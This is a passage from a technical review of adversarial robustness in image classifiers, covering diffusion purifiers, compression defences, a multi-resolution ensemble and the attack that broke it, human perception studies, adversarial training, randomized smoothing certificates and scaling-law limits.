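Other ways of running the diffusion model followed nearly the same curve. Two versions with rates of 0.25 and 0.24 kept 18.5% and 15.6% accuracy, respectively.

Measuring the rate takes only random noise and no gradient, so here a test of natural stability predicts accuracy under attack. But the prediction is limited because the curve depends on how far the classifier's boundary is from typical pictures, which researchers find by attacking the classifier. The rate is also an average over random directions, and an attacker can look for directions that shrink less. Liu and Wei found that purification largely preserves changes that follow the ways natural pictures vary.

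*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also helps explain why BPDA does so badly against these purifiers. Wang and colleagues mapped how several purifiers change clean pictures. BPDA's identity approximation suits simple filters and JPEG compression, which change a picture little. Diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to a clean picture, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the identity function does not match them.

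BPDA's identity approximation fails when a purifier changes how small differences between images pass through it, not merely when it changes the images a lot. If a purifier added the same large pattern to every image, the identity would still give the exact gradient. Diffusion purifiers, however, shrink differences in some directions much more than in others, as the compression results show, while the identity treats all directions alike. BPDA therefore uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

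Wang and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not need the gradient of the purifier being attacked. They built attacks on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the resulting pictures on other purifiers paired with the same classifier. At 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs that every system had classified correctly, their attack took 2.3 minutes per picture and succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 15.8% for BPDA with averaging. Keeping the purifier secret would therefore provide limited protection if the attacker has the classifier and can obtain a similar purifier.

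### Compression that restores realistic detail

Lossy compression also cleans a picture, because it discards fine detail that may include the attack. Some newer compression networks fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, when they rebuild the picture. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this realism makes the defence harder to attack. They compared two versions of the same defence by adjusting the realism setting of one network, CRDR. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet pictures under white-box PGD at 4/255.

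| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The realistic version did better throughout. Part of its lead comes from higher clean accuracy, but after 400 steps it had also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. Accuracy had nearly stopped falling by then, so the advantage is probably not just due to a short attack.

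The same test was misleading for a compression network called Hyperprior, which kept 78.9% accuracy after 400 attack steps, almost the same as its 79.2% on clean pictures. Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers and the attack did no worse, so the real gradient had been useless to the attack. When they used BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression, accuracy in their main test fell to 1.0%.

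They argue that CRDR's advantage is not gradient masking, because increasing realism did not make the loss more irregular near a picture. But the loss varied about six times as much with either version of CRDR as with the classifier alone. At 16/255, the imitation network sometimes gave a better attack than the true gradient, which is another sign of masking. A better attack might therefore lower the accuracies in both columns. Realism also didn't help classifiers that were already robust. CRDR reduced the accuracy of all 11 they tested from the RobustBench leaderboard.

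Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers while needing much less computation. They compare its 35.9% accuracy after ten attack steps with 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for a slower purifier by Lee and Kim that repeats the cleaning eight times. The diffusion figures come from attacks with 20 steps and averaging, so the comparison favours CRDR, whose accuracy falls to about 19% in longer attacks. They rightly object that Lee and Kim tested their own purifier only with the kind of attack that had beaten DiffPure, instead of designing a new one for it.

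### More noise and fewer steps

Newer purifiers can be easier to test because they run faster. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise than DiffPure and uses a correction step to preserve the picture's content. The correction aims for a result within a ring around the input, close enough to show the same object but outside the small region where the attacker has made the classifier fail. *NADD* uses a faster type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps on ImageNet, and it cleans a picture in 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for the eight-round purifier.

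The short chain also lets an attacker backpropagate through the whole defence, which removes the main weakness in DiffPure's original test. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best.

That lead is small compared with the differences between attacks. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave a figure 17 points higher than PGD with averaging, even when both used the better gradients. Nguyen and colleagues say their defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also suggest that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model". If so, some of the 44.2% may be due to adversarial examples being harder to find rather than fewer in number. Long PGD attacks that average over many more runs, and a test where the attacker knows the noise, would show how much.

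## A multi-resolution classifier modelled on the eye (2024)

Purifiers try to repair an attacked picture before an ordinary network labels it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) instead changed the network, basing their design on an explanation of why human vision is stable. They accept that static tests, in which networks and people agree on most photographs, miss the disagreements an active attacker would find. They hoped a network built more like human vision would leave fewer such disagreements for an attacker to find.

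### Resolutions, layers and votes

The eye constantly makes small involuntary movements called microsaccades, which span about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the eye can resolve about one arcminute, so even the smallest movement shifts the image by the equivalent of at least one pixel. The usual explanation is that these movements stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain interprets a stream of slightly different images instead of a single one.

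Their classifier imitates this by labelling several versions of a picture at once. It shrinks a 32-by-32-pixel picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges these copies to the original size and stacks them with the original. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

The coarse versions make fine patterns less useful to an attacker. Suppose each pixel of the smallest version averages 64 original pixels, and the attacker randomly moves every original value up or down by eight levels. The changes mostly cancel, so the average typically moves by one level (8/√64). To move it by eight levels, the attacker must change all 64 pixels in the same direction, which produces a coarser and more visible pattern.

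The classifier also uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152, a standard network. When they attacked the network's final label, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right answer. A picture of a dog, altered so that the network labelled it a car, still had the features of a dog in the middle layers. But each attack targeted a single layer, and accuracy at that layer fell to zero, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to fool many layers at once, which an attacker on the combined system would try to do.

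A voting rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that no single layer can decide the label:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score, or the median if the voters are equally good. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose one voter scores "dog" 5 and "car" 2, a second scores them 4 and 2, and an attacker has pushed a third voter's scores to 0 and 20. The average is 3 for "dog" and 8 for "car", so "car" would win. The first step of CrossMax subtracts each voter's highest score from both of its scores, which gives 0 and −3, 0 and −2, and −20 and 0. The second step changes nothing here, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are then 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins however high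 the attacker pushes the third voter's score for "car".

CrossMax can also mislead a gradient attack. The median score for "car" comes from one voter, so the gradient mostly shows how to influence that voter. Once that voter's score has risen far enough, a different voter supplies the median and the gradient changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan consider this an advantage, but in k-Winners-Take-All, similar switching hid adversarial examples without removing them.

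### The claimed accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for defences with random components, at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Several resolutions and CrossMax over layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
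| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Three combined, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best on the RobustBench leaderboard | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Matching or beating the leaderboard without adversarial training would have been a major advance, but the CIFAR-10 figures for the new networks come from only 128 pictures. That gives a margin of error of seven to nine points, which is too wide to tell whether the networks do better or worse than 73.7%. The leaderboard also excludes networks that make random choices, as these do.

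The figures in the table appear to be accuracies measured after the attacked pictures were fed back into the network. For three combined networks on CIFAR-100, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list 37.3% for the last stage of the attack. The figures probably differ because the defence makes new random choices each time it runs. As with DiffPure, the lower figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly.

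### Attacks that people can recognise

The attacks were further evidence for the defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey picture and changed it over 400 steps to raise the score of a chosen class. This produced recognisable pictures of apples, girls and other classes, whereas the same process on an ordinary network produced something like static. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255, the attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge, and a cloud into a mountain by using its white as snow. They propose that a network will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

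Earlier work gave this idea some support. Researchers had found recognisable gradients in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomized smoothing. These studies show that robust networks tend to have recognisable gradients, but the defence relied on the converse, that networks with recognisable gradients are robust.

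Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have recognisable gradients, without training them on attacks. They rewarded gradients that pointed in a direction a diffusion model associated with the class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 24.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 37.6% after adversarial training. Training for such gradients can produce some robustness, but the amount varies. When they used a single example picture from each class to set the direction, accuracy was 13.5% for the ResNet-18 and 0.2% for a vision transformer.

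Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable attacks on networks that have little resistance to small attacks. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together and, separately, CLIP models, which match pictures with text. They built the changes from many resolutions and added random shifts and noise during the search. One result looked like a sailing boat on a rough sea. Using several resolutions, shifts and noise can therefore make attacks recognisable even when the network is not robust. The new defence applies similar operations to every picture, so this processing may be why attacks on it are recognisable. Recognisable attacks do not rule out other adversarial examples that look like noise.

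Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by replacing CrossMax with a plain average in a lightly adversarially trained network. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 40.6%. They reasoned that the drop would have been much larger if CrossMax had been masking gradients. But the simplified network still used randomness, which can also mislead an attack.

### An attack that broke its own budget

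In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported that the defence was not robust. They found that the loss around a picture was full of spikes, much as it had been with k-Winners-Take-All. They also tested the attack on a modified problem where an adversarial example was certain to exist. The attack passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failure against the defence was weak evidence of robustness.

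Their new attack used two established techniques. They removed CrossMax while searching for a harmful change, which avoided the switching between voters, and they averaged over the defence's random choices. They initially reported that the attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this result was wrong because the attack had changed pictures by more than the allowed 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit to the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Fort measured maximum changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. Comparing each final picture with its original would have revealed the mistake, which Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior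 author, acknowledged in December 2024.

In the corrected evaluation, from February 2025, most of the claimed robustness still disappeared. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Fort objected that the attack had targeted a weak demonstration version. In a preliminary test before the correction, a stronger version using all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a properly limited attack. This suggests the design has some real robustness, but the figure is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. Fort describes the result as well above zero and does not claim that it confirms the original 48%.

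Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks did not really cause errors. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two attacked pictures and chose a label for each from a short list of classes. Most people chose the same labels as the network, which were "road" for the altered picture of a house and "mountain" for the altered picture of a sea. Under the error-region definition of an adversarial example, the new label is not an error if the change alters what the picture shows.

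But two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people often matched a network's label by guessing from superficial features such as colour and from the answers on offer. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. To explain the drop from 48% to 14%, the attack would have to change what people see in about a third of the test pictures. Fort writes that such changes were "not infrequent" but gives no rate.

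### How stable is human vision?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that their results made it less likely that human adversarial examples exist, because features modelled on the eye had protected a network against a white-box attacker. The later attacks removed most of the support for that argument.

Experiments on people provide more direct evidence. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether image changes designed to fool networks also influence people. In one experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 1/15 of a second and chose between two classes. The changes were large, up to 32 levels per pixel value. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same pattern was upside down. Part of this effect could have come from the pattern covering important details.

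Three further experiments, with almost 400 people each, used smaller changes and no time limit. In the most informative one, people saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette. One version moved networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted version could not explain correct answers to both questions.

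With changes of at most two levels, people chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points over sizes from 2 to 16 levels. People made few errors when they only had to name the object, even with changes of 16 levels. Human vision is therefore slightly sensitive to these patterns, but far more stable than the networks in this test.

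In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, ran a live version of the experiments with changes of two levels. About 50% more people raised their hands for the predicted picture than for the other, a split of about 60 to 40. This effect was much larger than the bias of 2–3 percentage points in the experiments, but the live version used only one pair of pictures.

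The lack of a time limit matters for the eye-movement theory because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had speculated that adversarial changes affect people only in very brief views, when the brain has few images to combine. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect even when people could look for as long as they liked.

These experiments also cannot measure how vulnerable a person would be to an attack designed for that person's brain. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human observer's answer, so the researchers had to use changes designed for networks. The 52% result shows that some influence is possible, but not how much influence a better attack could have.

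Even if human vision is the right standard, resistance to small changes does not make a network classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be about half because the two networks in each pair chose different labels, but the similar scores also show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

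A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to generate the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between these networks' accuracy under PGD and their agreement with people.

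## Adversarial training and certified smoothing: defences that have held within limits

The adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard have held up much better than the multi-resolution classifier that briefly seemed to beat them. They learned to resist attacks by training on them, which requires no theory of why networks are unstable. Randomized smoothing, the other defence that has held up, does start from a natural instability, because it uses a network's accuracy under random noise to prove how well it resists attacks. Both defences protect only against changes of a kind and size that the designer chose in advance.

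### Training on the worst change

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as the minimum of a maximum:

min over θ of the average over training pictures of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that most raises the loss for picture x with label y. The defender looks for parameters θ that keep even this loss low, which is the outer minimum. One training step on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 works as follows.

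1. The computer takes a small batch of labelled photographs and moves each to a random point within the budget.
2. It keeps the parameters fixed and runs seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each picture to raise the loss.
3. It keeps the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on them.
4. It discards the altered pictures. When the same photographs come up again, PGD attacks them afresh, because the network has changed.

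Step 3 ignores how the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. Suppose an attacker has only two permitted changes, with losses of 3 and 2. An adjustment that lowers the first loss to 2.9 also lowers the worst loss to 2.9. But if PGD had found only the second change, training might have lowered its loss to 1.9 and left the worst loss at 3. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds the worst changes only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

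The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack at large perturbation budgets, it learned to resist the narrow set of pictures that attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small digit classifiers that were accurate after ordinary training assigned every picture to the same class when trained against PGD.

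An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

### Why adaptive attacks have gained so little

Most of the successful attacks on other defences repaired a gradient or chose a loss that better matched the attacker's goal. An adversarially trained network leaves little to repair because it is an ordinary network with no preprocessing, random choices or separate detector. Its gradient is available and exact, and the defender has already used it to attack the network thousands of times during training.

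Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was getting stuck by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended with very different changes to the picture, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and released their networks for others to attack. The conjecture has held up well for CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, lowered the network's accuracy only about three points further than PGD had.

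"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" goes too far when it describes the robustness from adversarial training as "guaranteed", because projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in training, can miss the most damaging change to an image. The paper acknowledges that isolated changes with a much higher loss could exist. The evidence for adversarial training is therefore that many people have searched for such changes for years and found few.

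Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All lost this advantage because they obscured the gradient that PGD uses during training, and both were less robust than plain adversarial training.

### The current record and its cost

The table lists the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard as of July 2026, according to *VanillaBench*. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the best clean accuracy of any network without adversarial training.

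| Dataset and budget | Clean | Robust | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere.

The gap between the clean columns overstates the accuracy lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks differ in design from the robust ones and sometimes use more training data. When *VanillaBench* compares networks of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. It reports a much larger drop of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, but part of that looks like an error. Its baseline for the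 leading CIFAR-100 network works out to 95.34%, the same figure it uses for that design on CIFAR-10, while a similar network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues that removes small variations in a network's inner values after adversarial training has finished. This could make the network more stable, but it could also flatten the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the leader is less than two points ahead of the best network of the same design without MeanSparse, and an attack designed for the added step might change that gap.

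Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, ran such a test on a different addition. Wang replaced the last layer of adversarially trained networks with one that compares a picture's features with typical features of each class. These typical features depend partly on the network's first guess at the label, so they change abruptly when that guess changes, which can make standard attacks fail. Wang therefore also attacked several smoother substitutes, including the original network without the addition, and tested the resulting pictures on the full system.

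### What the training leaves out

A network trained against one kind of change may be weak against another. In the diffusion-purifier comparison, a network trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel value did far worse against attacks that limited the straight-line distance from the original image, and worse still against small spatial distortions. Adversarial training also made a CIFAR-10 network much worse at handling severe contrast loss, a natural disturbance.

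Resistance can also fall sharply just beyond the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's budget was only slightly larger. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey. A designer can train against several kinds of change together, but only those the designer has thought of.

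### Noise turned into a guarantee

A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary network on each and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker can alter the picture without changing that label. Suppose the network labels a noisy copy of picture x "panda" with a probability p above one half.

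1. The attacker moves x by a change δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Some copies may now get another label.
2. Many different networks would give "panda" the same share p at x. The defender has to assume the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. An argument from statistics, similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that this worst network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
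3. By the half-space formula, that boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move it is |δ| closer, so "panda" gets a share of Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p does at least as well.

The vote is therefore certain to stay the same within a radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the runner-up label has probability q, a more general version gives R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ), which is larger when the remaining votes are split among several labels. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

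The half-space formula gave the distance to the nearest error only if the boundary was flat. Here it holds for a boundary of any shape, because the guarantee covers the vote rather than the underlying network. In the earlier example, a ball of errors of radius 0.2 had its edge 0.01 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker can fool the network by moving the picture into the ball. But at σ = 0.1 the noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the moved picture and almost none of them fall in the ball, so the vote hardly changes.

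Nobody can compute exactly the probability p that a large network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of the image, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The defender first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then a fresh set of 100,000 to find how low p could plausibly be.

1. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000. That falls to 0.1% when p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The defender can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least this high.
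2. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81.
3. The certified radius is about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

A unanimous vote gives the largest radius possible with that many copies. If the defender could be sure only that 99% of copies agree, the radius would be 0.58. The limit grows slowly with more sampling, and a million unanimous copies would raise it from 3.8σ to about 4.3σ, a radius of 1.09.

Certified smoothing is the strongest counterexample to the claim that measurements of natural instability can never stop an adaptive attacker. The defender measures only how often a network errs under random noise. That error rate determines a radius within which no attacker can change the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the theorem behind the guarantee. Improving accuracy under noise enlarges the radius, so it also improves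 security. The narrower objection, that measurement alone does not stop attackers, still holds because the defender must also replace the network's own answer with the vote.

### What the certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures, because smoothing adds noise to the pictures and a network trained only on clean ones does badly on them. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each distance, meaning the share of 500 test pictures that had the correct label and a certified radius at least that large.

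| Distance | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly. Certifying at distance 0.5 lowers that accuracy by about nine points, and at 3.0 by more than 30.

These distances are short for large pictures. Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change one value by all 255 levels or 1,000 values by eight levels each. But changing every value of an ImageNet picture by one level moves it by 1.5. The leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a distance of up to 6.1, which is farther than 100,000 copies can certify even at σ = 1. CIFAR-10 pictures have far fewer values, so a radius of 0.95 covers any change of up to four levels per value.

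Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can compensate because they tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, so a picture four times as wide and tall can take four times as much noise and look the same after averaging, which makes the certified radius four times as large. But changing every value by one level also produces four times the distance in the larger picture, so the protection per pixel value stays the same.

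Computing a certificate for an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Labelling a picture without a certificate needs only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the vote was too close for the classifier to answer on 12% of clean pictures. The theorem guarantees that the winning label stays the same within a picture's radius, but the classifier can still decline to answer there. An attacker can make it decline often by moving a picture almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

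A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack on smoothing showed that someone who can make larger changes than the certificate covers may be able to produce a mislabelled picture with a large certified radius of its own.

### How far more computing power would help

Certificates cover short distances, so for larger budgets the best results still come from adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further it could go with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, which diffusion models and similar generators had produced, and fitted curves of the form

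loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. The values of B and E depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones.

The curves suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the previous record holder, was trained with the same computing power and beat it by about a point. With more computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures.

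They also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching their estimate of human performance, which is also about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates about a billionfold beyond the data. It also assumes one family of networks and one training method. The prediction is good evidence that scaling up this method is a poor route to human-level robustness, but weak evidence about where accuracy would level off with a different method.

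### Attacked pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that people would also mislabel some of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Their best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all the attacked pictures was 90.46%.

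The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Removing the 727 invalid pictures from the test raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

In 39% of the invalid pictures (about 280, or 2.8% of the test set), the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. For example, a small change had turned a horse into something people no longer called a horse. These are the clearest cases in which the attack changed what the picture showed. The other invalid pictures were unclear, and some may have been unclear before the attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and people also mislabelled some of the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three labellers from their own team are a small sample. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack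 targeted the network.

Such pictures become more common as networks become more robust. A faint pattern that people ignore can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. This sometimes changes the object itself, even within the same limit on the size of the perturbation.

### When the label ought to change

Robust accuracy compares the network's answer with the label of the original picture, so if an attacker turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still answers "3" counts as correct. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call a picture whose correct label has changed while the network's answer has not an *invariance-based adversarial example*. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit a network's excessive sensitivity, these exploit its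 lack of sensitivity. In the extreme case, an attacker can never change the answer of a network that gives every picture the same label, but that network is wrong about every other class.

A useful network can have the same fault. Digit classifiers that use thresholding, which turns every pixel fully black or fully white, resist most small changes. But Jacobsen and colleagues show two pictures that people read as a 1 and a 4 and that become identical after thresholding, so the network gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong.

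Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an attack. For each MNIST digit, they searched the training pictures of other classes for the one closest to it after small shifts and rotations, then changed the digit towards that picture within the budget. The attack used no network. They also made some pictures by hand, and counted a change as successful if more than 70% of people agreed on a new label.

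| Budget per pixel value | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Researchers altered images of digits to change how people read them, then tested the images on a network with a proof of its robustness. For 87% of test digits, the proof guaranteed that the network would keep the original digit's label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered automatically and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was sound, but the robustness it guaranteed made the network keep the old label on digits that people now read differently.

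No choice of budget removes this problem. Let ε* be the smallest change that alters a picture's true class. Some larger changes, such as slightly lightening the whole background, may leave the class the same. A network trained for a budget below ε* may still fail on those harmless changes, while training for a budget above ε* pushes it to ignore a change that matters. A better measure of distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

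MNIST makes the problem look worse than it is at the budgets used for photographs. The MNIST change of 0.4 per value is about 100 levels, while the CIFAR-10 budget is eight. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that attacks of up to eight levels alter or obscure the object in at most about 7% of test pictures. The conflict will matter more if designers manage to train for larger budgets.

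A perfectly stable network is the wrong goal for a defender, because some abrupt changes in its output within the perturbation budget are correct, and robust accuracy counts them as failures.

### The set of pictures a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why robustness remains hard. (Fort also co-designed the multi-resolution classifier.) They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for cats as all the pictures it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. If this set fills nearly all of picture space, every photograph of a dog or a truck has a "cat" picture close by.

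To sample the set, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal components, the number of directions is roughly

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure of dimension is ten for a set that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. It is also about ten for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class. It is about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network's perceptual manifold, and about 250 for those of the most robust networks. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under AutoAttack had manifolds of lower dimension.

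Samples from the most robust networks also sometimes looked right. Those from a network with 71% robust accuracy were recognisable for "horse", "dog" and "deer", and their manifolds had dimensions between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every sample looked like static. A network can therefore be considerably robust to attack without representing a class such as "cat" the way people do.

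The correlation is real, but the sampling method may have produced part of it. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs to change static only slightly before the network confidently classifies it as a cat. The samples therefore stay close to the static they started from, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A high dimension may thus be another sign of vulnerability, not its cause. The 90% threshold also affects networks differently. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes most real photographs from their manifolds.

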